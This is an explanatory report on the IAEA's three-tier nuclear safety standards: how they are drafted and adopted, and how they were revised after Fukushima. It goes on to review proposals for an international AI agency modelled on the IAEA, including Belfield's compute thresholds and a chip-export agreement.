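# The IAEA's three-tier safety standards as a model for international AI standards

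## What the three tiers contain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and publishes standards for its safe use. It issued its first safety standard, on handling radioisotopes, in December 1958, and by 2019 it had about 130, covering power plants, research reactors, medical and industrial radiation sources, waste and transport. It sorts them into three tiers: one short statement of principles, fourteen sets of requirements, and a large collection of guides. Some writers on AI governance have proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

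### Safety, security and safeguards

The agency does three jobs that are easy to confuse, partly because their names sound alike. Safety work aims to prevent accidents and limit the harm when one happens. Security work aims to stop people from stealing radioactive material or sabotaging a plant. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An engineer testing a reactor's cooling pumps is doing safety work, a guard at the gate is doing security work, and an inspector counting fuel assemblies is applying safeguards.

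The IAEA Statute covers safeguards in Article III.A.5 and safety standards in Article III.A.6. Article III.A.6 authorises the agency, in consultation with the relevant United Nations bodies, to establish or adopt standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property", including standards for labour conditions. The agency can apply these standards to its own operations, to projects that use materials or services it has supplied, and to other activities when a state asks. The article gives it no general power to impose them on states.

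The IAEA publishes security guidance in a separate series, but some measures serve both safety and security, such as controls on who may enter a store of radioactive sources. The two aims can also conflict. For example, a door that keeps intruders out can slow an emergency crew. The IAEA therefore tells designers to plan safety and security together so that neither undermines the other.

### The Safety Fundamentals: one objective, ten principles

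The top tier holds a single document, the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), whose series number is SF-1. It runs to 21 pages, and its drafters had in mind senior officials who may know little about radiation. The one objective is "to protect people and the environment from harmful effects of ionizing radiation", the kind of radiation with enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. A qualification follows at once: the protection must not unduly limit the activities that give rise to the radiation. The ten principles, in plain words, are these:

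1. Whoever runs a facility or activity has the prime responsibility for its safety and cannot delegate it.
2. Governments must maintain a legal framework for safety, including an independent regulatory body (the national authority that licenses and inspects nuclear facilities).
3. Organisations must lead and manage for safety, starting at the top.
4. A facility or activity must do more good than harm.
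5. Protection must be as good as anyone can reasonably make it.
6. No individual may bear an unacceptable risk.
7. Protection extends to people far away, to later generations and to the environment.
8. Everyone involved must make all practical efforts to prevent accidents and to limit their effects.
9. Operators and governments must prepare for emergencies.
10. Action against radiation that nobody regulates, such as radon in homes or residues from old mines, must be worth its costs.

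Principles 4, 5 and 6 complement one another. A practice can bring a large net benefit (Principle 4) and keep total exposure as low as is reasonable (Principle 5), yet still give a few workers most of the dose. Principle 6 protects those workers by limiting the dose to any individual. With only that limit, an operator could let everyone's dose rise to just below it, so Principle 5 requires the operator to go lower wherever that is reasonable.

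SF-1 contains no dose figure and no rule for building a reactor. The IAEA leaves those to the tiers below.

### The Safety Requirements and the word "shall"

The middle tier turns the principles into conditions that a government, regulator or operator can meet or fail to meet. Seven general sets of conditions apply to all kinds of facilities and activities, and seven specific sets each cover one kind of facility or one subject, such as the choice of site.

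| General Safety Requirements (GSR) | Specific Safety Requirements (SSR) |
|---|---|
| Part 1: government, law and regulation | SSR-1: evaluation of sites |
| Part 2: leadership and management | SSR-2/1: design of nuclear power plants |
| Part 3: radiation protection | SSR-2/2: commissioning and operation of nuclear power plants |
| Part 4: safety assessment | SSR-3: research reactors |
| Part 5: handling of waste before disposal | SSR-4: nuclear fuel cycle facilities |
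| Part 6: decommissioning | SSR-5: disposal of waste |
| Part 7: emergencies | SSR-6: transport |

Parts 1, 2 and 7 of the general requirements address Principles 2, 3 and 9, respectively, almost by name. The specific requirements do not repeat the general ones, so the designer of a power reactor has to work from several sets at once.

The IAEA writes every requirement as a "shall" statement. According to its *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines* page, if a facility falls short of a requirement, the responsible parties must take measures to reach or restore the required level of safety. Many requirements do not specify who is responsible, but the IAEA's position is that the appropriate party is still responsible for meeting them. The "shall" wording also makes it easy for national regulators to adopt a requirement into their own rules, which is how it usually becomes legally binding.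 The IAEA accepts that an older operating reactor may be unable to meet every current design requirement, and expects a comparison with the current requirements to identify which improvements are reasonably practicable.

Some requirements rest on a measurable quantity. GSR Part 3 has 52 requirements, and Requirement 12 obliges the government or regulatory body to set dose limits. *GSR Part 3 Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (Guzmán López-Ocón, 2024), a training presentation by the head of the agency's radiation protection unit, gives the limits in millisieverts (mSv). A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose that accounts for harm to the body. A worker may receive an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year, so a worker who receives 50 mSv in one year has 50 mSv left for the other four. The limit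 for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year, with a higher dose allowed in an exceptional year if the five-year average stays within 1 mSv. The limits apply to planned exposures and exclude the doses that patients receive in treatment.

These numbers rest on an estimate that the risk of cancer rises by about 5 percentage points per sievert. For doses below about 100 mSv, radiation protection assumes that risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. On that assumption, a year at the worker's average limit adds about one chance in a thousand of cancer, and a year at the public limit adds about one in 20,000. The assumption is a prudent convention. At very low doses the effect is too small for population studies to detect, and Guzmán López-Ocón shows several other dose-response curves that scientists consider plausible. The limits therefore combine a measurable dose, an agreed assumption about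 the effect of small doses, and a judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

### The Safety Guides and the word "should"

The rest of the series consists of more than a hundred Safety Guides. They recommend ways of meeting the requirements, using "should" statements.

This "should" is stronger than the everyday word. It signals an international consensus that an operator needs to take the recommended measure or "equivalent alternative measures" that are just as safe. The IAEA guide *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (SSG-3, Rev. 1, 2024) goes a little further and encourages any method that achieves the purpose of the analysis, including new ones. In practice the operator has to persuade the regulatory body, because under SF-1 nobody may build and start up a facility until that body is satisfied that the safety measures are adequate.

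### One example from top to bottom

Principle 8, on preventing accidents, relies mainly on defence in depth, which means several consecutive and independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. When defence in depth is properly implemented, no single technical, human or organisational failure can cause that harm.

Much of this protection depends on the levels failing independently. Suppose each of three levels fails once in every hundred times the plant needs it (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If a single flood can disable all three, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of that flood, and the second and third levels give no protection against it.

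One tier down, the IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the 2016 set of requirements for reactor design, turns this into Requirement 7: "The design of a nuclear power plant shall incorporate defence in depth." The levels must be independent "as far as is practicable", a phrase that leaves room for argument in a way that 20 mSv does not. There are five of them:

1. Sound siting, design and construction keep the plant within normal operation.
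2. Control systems detect the deviations that happen anyway and bring the plant back.
3. If a deviation still grows into an accident, safety systems prevent damage to the reactor core, or at least any release that would call for protective action outside the site.
4. If those systems fail, further features limit the severe accident and the contamination it causes.
5. Emergency plans, on and off the site, deal with whatever escapes.

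The paragraphs under Requirement 7 bar an operator from running a plant with one level out of service on the grounds that the others still work. As far as practicable, the first level, or at most the second, must be able to stop every failure likely during the plant's life from becoming an accident. The design must also put several physical barriers between the fuel and the outside world. *IAEA Specific Safety Requirements SSR-2/1(Rev.1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (Poghosyan, 2025) lists three for a typical reactor: the metal cladding around the fuel, the primary cooling system and the containment building.

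None of this specifies a calculation for an analyst to perform. Requirement 10 of the same standard calls for both deterministic and probabilistic safety assessments, and the guides explain how to carry them out.

A deterministic analysis assumes that something has gone wrong and calculates how the plant responds. The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2019 guide numbered SSG-2 (Rev. 1), recommends starting with a list of initiating events that covers all credible equipment failures and operator errors, including failures caused by fires, floods or earthquakes. The analyst groups events that challenge the plant in the same way. For example, "loss of main feedwater" typically includes one or all of the main feedwater pumps stopping, as well as a break in the feedwater piping that valves can close off. The analyst also accounts for the further failures each event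 would cause. If part of the electrical supply fails, the analyst assumes that everything it powers is unavailable. A computer simulation then calculates pressures, temperatures, coolant flows and loads on the barriers over time, as well as the "source term", the amount and isotopic make-up of any radioactive material that gets out.

The analyst compares these results with acceptance criteria that the regulatory body has approved. In Poghosyan's examples, the criteria are looser for rarer events. For disturbances expected more than once in a hundred years, the acceptable dose is the same as in normal operation, 0.1 millisieverts a year. For accidents expected once every hundred to ten thousand years, the acceptable dose is typically a few millisieverts.

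Probabilistic analysis estimates how often things will go wrong. SSG-3 covers Level 1, in which the analyst traces the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimates how frequent they are. (Level 2 extends the analysis to releases of radioactive material, and Level 3 to public health and contaminated land.) The IAEA cites example targets from its nuclear safety advisory group: core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation for an existing reactor, and once in 100,000 for a future one. At the first figure, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one damaged core a century on average. Countries choose their own numbers, which some treat as strict limits and others as goals.

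SSR-2/1 requires designers to use the probabilistic analysis to check that no single feature or event contributes disproportionately to the risk and that the levels of defence are, as far as practicable, independent. If a flood could disable three levels at once, for example, the analysis should show that flooding accounts for a large share of the total risk.

### Why the tiers are separate

The IAEA can revise the lower tiers without reopening the principles, and regularly does. Its catalogue still lists the 2006 text of SF-1. *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012) replaced an older set of design requirements, and a 2016 revision replaced the 2012 version. SSG-2, from 2009, has a new edition from 2019, and SSG-3, from 2010, has one from 2024.

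The 2016 revision followed the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. According to Poghosyan, the IAEA's review found no significant weaknesses in the design requirements and produced a small set of amendments to increase independence between the levels of defence, widen margins against extreme natural hazards, and strengthen provision for backup power and cooling. The IAEA then updated SSG-2, partly to reflect these amendments, but left the ten principles unchanged.

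Methods of analysis change even without an accident. Early analysts made up for gaps in their knowledge by using pessimistic assumptions throughout. Experiments and better computer codes have since made realistic models possible, and analysts now know that combining many pessimistic assumptions can hide important effects or make errors cancel out. The IAEA now suggests in SSG-2 that the wholly pessimistic approach be used only where knowledge and experimental support are limited. If the agency had written that approach into SF-1, it would have had to revise the principles to drop it.

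Revising the principles is slow. SF-1 merged three earlier statements of principle, on nuclear installations, radioactive waste and radiation protection. The Board of Governors, a group of member states, asked for the merger in 1995. Drafting meetings began in 2000, and the Board approved the text in 2006, with eight other international organisations as co-sponsors. The drafters judged that some of the old principles were really requirements, and moved them down a tier.

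Separating the tiers also helps with unfamiliar technology. The IAEA wrote the requirements in SSR-2/1 mainly for water-cooled reactors and allows their use for other types "with judgement". The guide SSG-2 also draws mainly on experience with water-cooled plants. The ten principles still apply in full to a very different reactor, but its designer has to adapt the requirements and may find that parts of the guides do not fit.

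## How the standards are written and how states take them up

### The top tier came last

The IAEA mostly built its three tiers from the bottom up, working out the details before the principles. Its 1958 standard on handling radioisotopes, No. 1 in the agency's Safety Series, covered a single practical job. According to *History, Process and Current Status of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Delattre, 2011), a presentation by the head of the agency's standards unit, the IAEA spent the years up to 1973 collecting experience and using it to work out what the requirements should be.

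From 1974 the agency ran four structured programmes, still starting with practice and working up to principles. The Board of Governors approved statements of principle only near the end of that period, for nuclear installations in June 1993, radioactive waste in March 1995 and radiation protection in June 1995.

Each field also had its own way of drafting and reviewing documents, so some of the publications did not fit together, as Delattre explains in a later presentation, *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (2024). In August 1995 the agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, presented the Board with a single process for all fields. Since 1996 committees of senior experts have reviewed the drafts. At first there was one committee each for nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety, and a fifth for emergencies was added later. The Commission on Safety Standards sits above the committees,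 and its members are senior officials responsible for safety regulation in their countries.

The IAEA did not merge its three statements of principle into SF-1 until 2006, although it considered them "technically compatible" and different only in wording. Delattre dates the top-down approach from that year. In 2008 the agency began to rework the general requirements to fit this approach. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety* reported that the Board had approved the last of the seven, on leadership and management, which the IAEA published in 2016. The orderly structure is therefore only about ten years old, and for most of the agency's history regulators worked with a much looser collection of documents.

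### From a gap to a published standard

A new standard starts with a gap analysis, in which staff show that the existing standards leave something out. For a revision, they analyse feedback from users instead. A technical officer at the IAEA then writes a document preparation profile, which sets out why the text is needed, what it will cover, where it belongs in the series and when it should be ready. The review committees and the Commission must approve this profile, so national officials debate whether a standard should exist before they see a draft.

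The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), an internal manual, divides the work into 14 steps and gives a minimum time for each.

| Step | What happens | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical officer writes the profile | 1 month |
| 2 | Internal committee reviews the profile | 2 weeks |
| 3 | Review committees decide on the profile | 3 months |
| 4 | Commission decides on the profile | 2.5 months |
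| 5 | Staff and outside experts write the draft | 2 to 12 months |
| 6 | Internal committee reviews the draft | 1 month |
| 7 | Review committees clear the draft for comment | 3 months |
| 8 | Member states comment | 5 to 7 months |
| 9 | Technical officer responds to the comments | 1 month |
| 10 | Internal committee reviews the new draft | 2 months |
| 11 | Review committees approve the new draft | 2 months |
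| 12 | Editors finish the text and the Commission endorses it | 4 months |
| 13 | Board of Governors approves it (Fundamentals and Requirements only) | 3.5 months |
| 14 | Publication | 1 month |

For a set of requirements, these minimums add up to between 31.5 and 43.5 months. The lower figure assumes two months of drafting, the time the IAEA gives for an addendum to an existing text. The Director General approves Safety Guides, so they skip Step 13 and take at least 28 months. These totals exclude the gap analysis, which comes before Step 1.

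Reading and commenting take up about 14 months, close to half of the shortest possible schedule. At five of the steps, the text must be ready two months before a committee or the Commission meets, which accounts for ten months. Member states normally get another 120 days to comment.

The IAEA expects each state to consult its own interested parties and send back one combined set of comments. The technical officer has to list every comment and show how it was handled. If a state and an observer organisation disagree, the state's comment takes precedence. When the committees see the draft again at Step 11, they are supposed to check only how the officer dealt with the comments. A dissatisfied committee can send the draft back, and the IAEA can also abandon it. A standards specialist checks the terminology and logic, and must also reword or delete "statements likely to have adverse political,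 financial or other consequences" for the agency.

Governments have so many chances to object that few should find anything shocking in the final text, which makes it easier for them to adopt. This process probably also helps explain phrases such as "as far as is practicable".

It also limits how many standards the agency can produce. In 2011 Delattre wrote that the agency could produce eight or nine a year and that standards were usually revised every ten years. By 2024 there were 134 standards, about a fifth of them under revision. At that pace, revising all 134 would take 15 to 17 years, so the IAEA cannot keep the whole series on a ten-year cycle unless it works faster or revises several standards together.

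### The revision after Fukushima

The IAEA tried to do both after the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. That September, its member states endorsed an action plan that called for a review of the standards through the existing process, but "in a more efficient manner". Staff compared the standards with what investigators had learned so far. In March 2012 the Commission agreed to start amending five sets of requirements together: those on government and regulation, site evaluation, reactor design, reactor operation and safety assessment.

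The profile for this work, the IAEA's *Revision through addenda* (2012), includes the first list of proposed changes. Backup power would have to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel pools cool through several days of blackout. At sites with several reactors, operators would have to check that shared emergency equipment would be enough if every reactor had an accident at once. The regulatory body would have to be able to decide independently in emergencies as well as in normal times. Staff also wanted a provision for mobile equipment but had not yet worked out which paragraph to put it in.

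Staff began drafting before the Commission had approved the profile. They planned for the Board's approval in December 2013 and publication in early 2014, less than two years after the date of the profile. This schedule was ambitious, since the minimum times in the 2020 manual for the same steps add up to more than 30 months. The committees were due to review the first draft in October or November 2012, but the draft that the IAEA (2013) sent them is dated April 2013, with comments due in late May. The revised design requirements came out in 2016, about two years late and five years after the accident.

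Reactor operators and national regulators acted without waiting for the new text. In its final report on the action plan, the IAEA (2015) recorded that every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety with nuclear power plants had reported on how its plants would withstand extreme natural events. Most of these assessments had been peer reviewed, and plants had already added mobile generators and pumps. The standard largely codified a change that was already under way, so the five-year delay did less harm than it might have if operators had waited for instructions.

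### Whom the standards bind

Under the Statute, the standards bind the IAEA itself, and bind states only in operations that the agency assists. If the IAEA helps a country set up a radiotherapy centre, the country has to apply the standards to that centre, but the agreement for the project does not extend them to its other hospitals. Elsewhere, states adopt the standards "at their own discretion", and the agency does not penalise those that ignore them.

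Even so, the standards have a good deal of influence, mostly through national regulators. Some countries formally adopt IAEA texts, others use them directly, and others, including the UK, check their own rules against them. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that it used the standards as a benchmark when it reviewed its Safety Assessment Principles, and does the same for its more detailed technical guides. The standards also fed into the reference levels of WENRA, an association of western European regulators. Because ONR coordinates the British comments on IAEA drafts, it also helps shape the standards it later checks its own guidance against.

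In the IAEA's long-term plan (2025), the Commission argues for keeping the safety standards stable, partly because states may have built parts of them, especially the principles and requirements, into their own regulations.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States have accepted some binding duties by treaty. A diplomatic conference adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) on 17 June 1994. It was to enter into force 90 days after the twenty-second ratification, provided 17 of the ratifying states each had at least one installation whose reactor had sustained a chain reaction.

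The Convention imposes general safety duties. Its parties report on how they carry out these duties and review each other's reports at regular meetings. The treaty does not make the IAEA standards law, but the agency recommends that parties use them to assess their own performance. Rafael Grossi, who later became the IAEA's Director General, called the Convention a "consultation and incentive forum". This is a fair description, since a government with a weak report can expect awkward questions from its peers but no fine.

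### Peer review missions

The IAEA also sends teams of experts to countries that ask for a review. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service examines a country's regulatory body and legal framework against the standards, and other services cover waste and emergency preparedness. These reviews help a government find weaknesses, but the IAEA cannot force it to fix them.

The legal basis for the peer review missions is somewhat circular. Requirement 14 of GSR Part 1, the standard on government and regulation, obliges governments to take part in international arrangements "including international peer reviews". But the requirement is itself voluntary for most states, so a government can decline both the standard and the mission. The IAEA also uses the missions' findings when it revises the standards. In the 2025 plan, the Commission asks for these findings to be collected more systematically.

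### The transport regulations

SSR-6, on the transport of radioactive material, comes closest to being law worldwide. The IAEA's training slides *International Safety Standards* list four aims for the regulations: keeping the contents inside the package, controlling the radiation outside it, preventing an accidental chain reaction and preventing damage from heat.

These rules gain legal force through other organisations. The International Maritime Organization includes them in its code for dangerous goods at sea, and the International Civil Aviation Organization includes them in its instructions for air cargo. Treaties on safety at sea and on civil aviation make those documents mandatory. A company that flies a radioactive source abroad must therefore follow rules that began as an IAEA standard, even though the standard is not itself binding.

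This works better for transport than for power plants because a package may cross several borders in a day, and carriers would struggle if each country had its own rules. A power plant stays in one place, under one regulatory body.

The IAEA encourages something similar through co-sponsorship, in which another international organisation puts its name to a standard. The agency expects co-sponsors of a set of requirements to use it as a basis for their own requirements and for advice to their member states.

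### The failed attempt to amend the Convention

Switzerland tried to strengthen the treaty itself after the Fukushima accident, which had contaminated land and forced more than 160,000 people to leave their homes. In December 2013 it proposed an addition to Article 18, which covers design and construction. Plants would have to be designed and built with the objectives of preventing accidents and, if one happened anyway, avoiding releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. The same objectives would "also be applied to existing plants", to identify and carry out appropriate improvements. Including existing plants mattered a great deal because an old reactor is usually much harder to change than one that hasn't been built yet.

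In spring 2014 two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. Grossi then chaired a working group that met at least eight times. The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) cited diplomats who said that the United States had blocked the amendment. Opponents argued that it would get stuck in lengthy parliamentary ratification. Grossi worried that the parties would end up with a "two tiered, two speed" system, which could easily have happened if some had ratified the amendment and others had not.

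The conference met on 9 February 2015 and made decisions by consensus, so the earlier two-thirds majority did little to help the Swiss. The IAEA's summary report, *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015), records that the parties could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

The Declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". National rules are to "take into account the relevant IAEA Safety Standards". These principles guide the parties "as appropriate" and do not change their treaty obligations. However, the parties agreed to report on the principles at their next review meeting and to examine the technical standards that each country used.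 They also asked the IAEA to consider adding the technical content to its safety standards.

Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, seems to have had mixed views of the result. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the major nuclear countries "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved". In ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland. Both views are defensible. The Declaration took effect at once and covered every party, which an amendment might not have done for many years, if ever. But it was a political commitment rather than the legal duty Switzerland had sought.

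### Gaps for new reactor types

The IAEA wrote the standards mainly for large water-cooled plants, but developers are now working on small modular reactors, which they can build partly in factories, and on reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. The IAEA counted more than 80 new designs and expected some to be in use by 2030.

The IAEA's *Applicability of IAEA Safety Standards to Non-Water Cooled Reactors and Small Modular Reactors* (2023) presents the findings of more than 150 experts from 30 countries on how well the standards fit these designs. The review covered over 90 standards and found gaps, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA publication assesses applicability of current safety standards to innovative technologies*. The agency had aimed for technology-neutral standards, but concedes that their content sometimes reflects the dominance of large water-cooled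 plants. Some molten salt reactors, for example, use liquid fuel, which has no metal cladding to serve as a barrier.

The IAEA now plans to fully revise SSR-2/1, its design requirements, and to sort the existing requirements into three groups. Those in the first group already apply to every type of reactor and can stay as they are. Those in the second need only small changes of wording. Those in the third make sense only for water-cooled plants on land, so the drafters will keep them and write equivalents for other types. The agency expects Requirements 1 to 42, which set out the general approach to safety, to stay mostly neutral between technologies. Most of the work will be on Requirements 43 to 82, which deal with particular plant systems. The new scope will include floating plants and nuclear merchant ships, but not reactors for aircraft or spacecraft.

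By January 2026 the profile for this revision had reached Step 4. If drafting takes 12 months and every other step takes its minimum time, the new requirements will appear in early 2029, shortly before the date by which the IAEA expected some of the new reactors to be running. Experience after Fukushima suggests it could well take longer. A guide on how to demonstrate the safety of new technology is also slow in coming. The IAEA's profile for it, *Safety demonstration of innovative technology in power reactor designs*, dates from 2022, and the guide was still in draft when the agency wrote its plan for SSR-2/1.

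The Commission wants to speed up the process while keeping the three tiers. In the 2025 plan, it asks for a review of how long each step takes and suggests that small or simple changes should go through faster. It also wants the IAEA to decide on revisions according to their importance for safety and the pace of developments, rather than the age of a standard. For subjects that experts do not understand well enough, it recommends other publications instead of guides, such as Safety Reports, which the agency can issue without a consensus of all its member states. The 2023 review of new reactor types was a Safety Report.

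## Who has proposed the IAEA pattern for AI, and what they would copy

People have been calling for an "IAEA for AI" since 2023, but they have different parts of the agency in mind. Some want a single world body for AI, some want inspectors like the IAEA's, and a few are interested in the agency's safety standards, though proposals rarely mention the three tiers.

### The calls of 2023

The best-known call is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. An international authority would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would need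 no licence or audit. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it.

This proposal mainly borrows the IAEA's inspections. The authority would track computing power and energy use, much as safeguards inspectors account for nuclear material. It would also have powers that the IAEA lacks, such as restricting deployment, which in nuclear safety is up to national regulators. The proposal includes safety standards only as something to test against. It doesn't specify who would write them or mention tiers.

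António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea three weeks later. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) described the idea as a proposal by some AI executives. Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023) quotes Guterres as saying at a press conference on 12 June that he would be "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and that he planned to set up a high-level advisory body first. These remarks were about the agency as a whole. According to Organiser's *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), he also pointed out that only member states could create one.

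*Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, traces the call for nuclear regulation to the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who spoke to a US Senate committee in December 1945. The IAEA opened in July 1957, more than eleven years later. The commentary suggests that AI regulation could move faster, partly because people already discuss the dangers of AI in public, whereas early nuclear work was secret.

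### Lessons from the agency's safety work

The RSIS commentary looks more closely than the 2023 calls at the IAEA's day-to-day work, and draws three lessons. The first is that an international AI agency could help align the rules that the United States, the European Union, China and south-east Asian countries are writing separately. The second is that it should share information widely, as the IAEA does with its public data on reactors. The third is that it should help less advanced countries build expertise through training, staff development and professional networks.

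All of this would help countries use safety standards, since a regulator without trained staff can do little with a technical guide. But the commentary never mentions the tiers and doesn't explain how the new agency would turn four divergent sets of rules into one. The IAEA dealt with this problem by seeking agreement on principles and requirements while allowing different methods of meeting them.

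At least one introductory guide to the IAEA for people in AI governance describes all three tiers, with examples from each, and explains that states may manage nuclear safety however they wish. But it only briefly surveys programmes that might be relevant to AI, and it doesn't work out what an AI version of the tiers would contain.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

The academic literature is larger, but much of it concerns weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear experience to make recommendations about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up the reference lists of the works found. The review includes only works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and engage properly with a nuclear case or theory.

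Hatz sorts the works into four groups:

- **Early history.** These works study the first attempts to control nuclear technology. One example is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance.
- **Security strategy.** These apply ideas such as deterrence to competition between states over AI.
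- **International institutions and agreements.** This group includes most of the discussion of the IAEA, along with work on arms control and verification.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** These take lessons from national regulators of nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries.

The IAEA's safety standards fall between the last two groups. Researchers who write about the IAEA often focus on monitoring and verification, while those who write about nuclear safety tend to look at national bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The nuclear safety researchers recommend, for example, that AI developers show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds, and that developers decide in advance which incidents they must report. The review doesn't mention the three tiers or discuss the IAEA's international requirements on safety assessment and regulation.

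Some of this gap may come from the search. Hatz's examples of search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", but not "nuclear safety". Broader terms such as "nuclear technology" and the reference lists would have caught some of the missing work, but probably not all.

Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits, and many researchers would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one. Cha's 2024 article on the IAEA's nuclear safety regulations seems closest to the subject of standards. Hatz lists Cha among the writers who see a use for functions like the IAEA's, such as setting standards, doing technical research and applying safeguards. But Hatz also cites Cha for the view that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, because it is diffuse and changes quickly, and that directly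 copying the agency would be inappropriate.

The review's central finding is that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies are very different. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. I would put less weight on this finding for the three tiers, because copying them means using the IAEA as a template, and Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly requires much closer similarity.

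### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives one of the more detailed plans. (The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.) Belfield thought the 2023 calls lacked a substantive proposal and set out to supply one.

The plan starts with national rules for very large training runs. Belfield takes as the usual threshold 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. That is five times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A company above the threshold would have four duties, which would become stricter over time:

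1. It would notify the government before training starts. Later it might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe, and wait for approval.
2. It would report how it protects the model from theft, and later meet set levels of security.
3. It would report large data centres and large foreign computing jobs, and later accept audits.
4. It would share the results of its safety tests. Later, a regulator could delay or refuse a release.

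The next step is to harmonise these rules between countries. Governments would want to know that others were not undercutting them, and companies would not want to supply the same information in a dozen forms. Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases. It would develop standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and the sharing of benefits.

| Phase | What happens |
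|---|---|
| 1 | National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, evaluate a new generation of frontier AI |
| 2 | The institutes share data and agree on methods of testing |
| 3 | Governments use the international AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and harmonise their rules |
| 4 | Monitors compare companies' promises with what they have done, and try out remote checks |
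| 5 | Auditors try out inspections of data centres |

The standards would come from phases 2 and 3. If the institutes agreed on the best steps for testing a particular danger, the result would look much like a Safety Guide. An agreement between governments on how much risk is too much, and what a company must do at that point, would be closer to a Safety Requirement. The technical work would come first, as it did at the IAEA. Belfield doesn't present these as tiers, however, and the plan has no equivalent of SF-1. The nearest thing is a "dual mandate" to promote frontier AI and keep it safe, adapted from the IAEA Statute.

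Remote checks could be fairly unobtrusive. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. On-site inspections would come much later, since the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

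The plan confuses safety with safeguards. Belfield calls the proposed rules "safeguard standards" and compares them to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". But a reactor with poor emergency cooling could pass a safeguards inspection. Belfield's agency would send inspectors to check compliance with safety standards, which would go considerably beyond what the IAEA does.

### Access to chips as the incentive

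To get states to accept this, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. He models it on Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards.

The threat could be effective because new chips make old ones obsolete within months or a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group could run the scheme. The scheme would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

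A country that needed imported chips to train frontier AI would then have to follow the standards in practice, even though they would formally be optional. The IAEA already attaches a similar condition to the projects it assists, and Belfield's agreement would extend it to a whole industry.

Belfield acknowledges that companies might smuggle chips or find ways to train with fewer of them, and that states without access might resent the arrangement, as many resent the NPT. Belfield also thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes China. The plan assumes that computing power will keep driving progress in AI, and Belfield accepts that the case for these institutions becomes much weaker if it doesn't.

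### Certifying countries: the International AI Organisation

Robert Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation in 2023 that would certify countries and other jurisdictions, while national regulators would remain responsible for companies. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and facilities such as data centres itself. Belfield describes the difference between the two proposals as one of degree.

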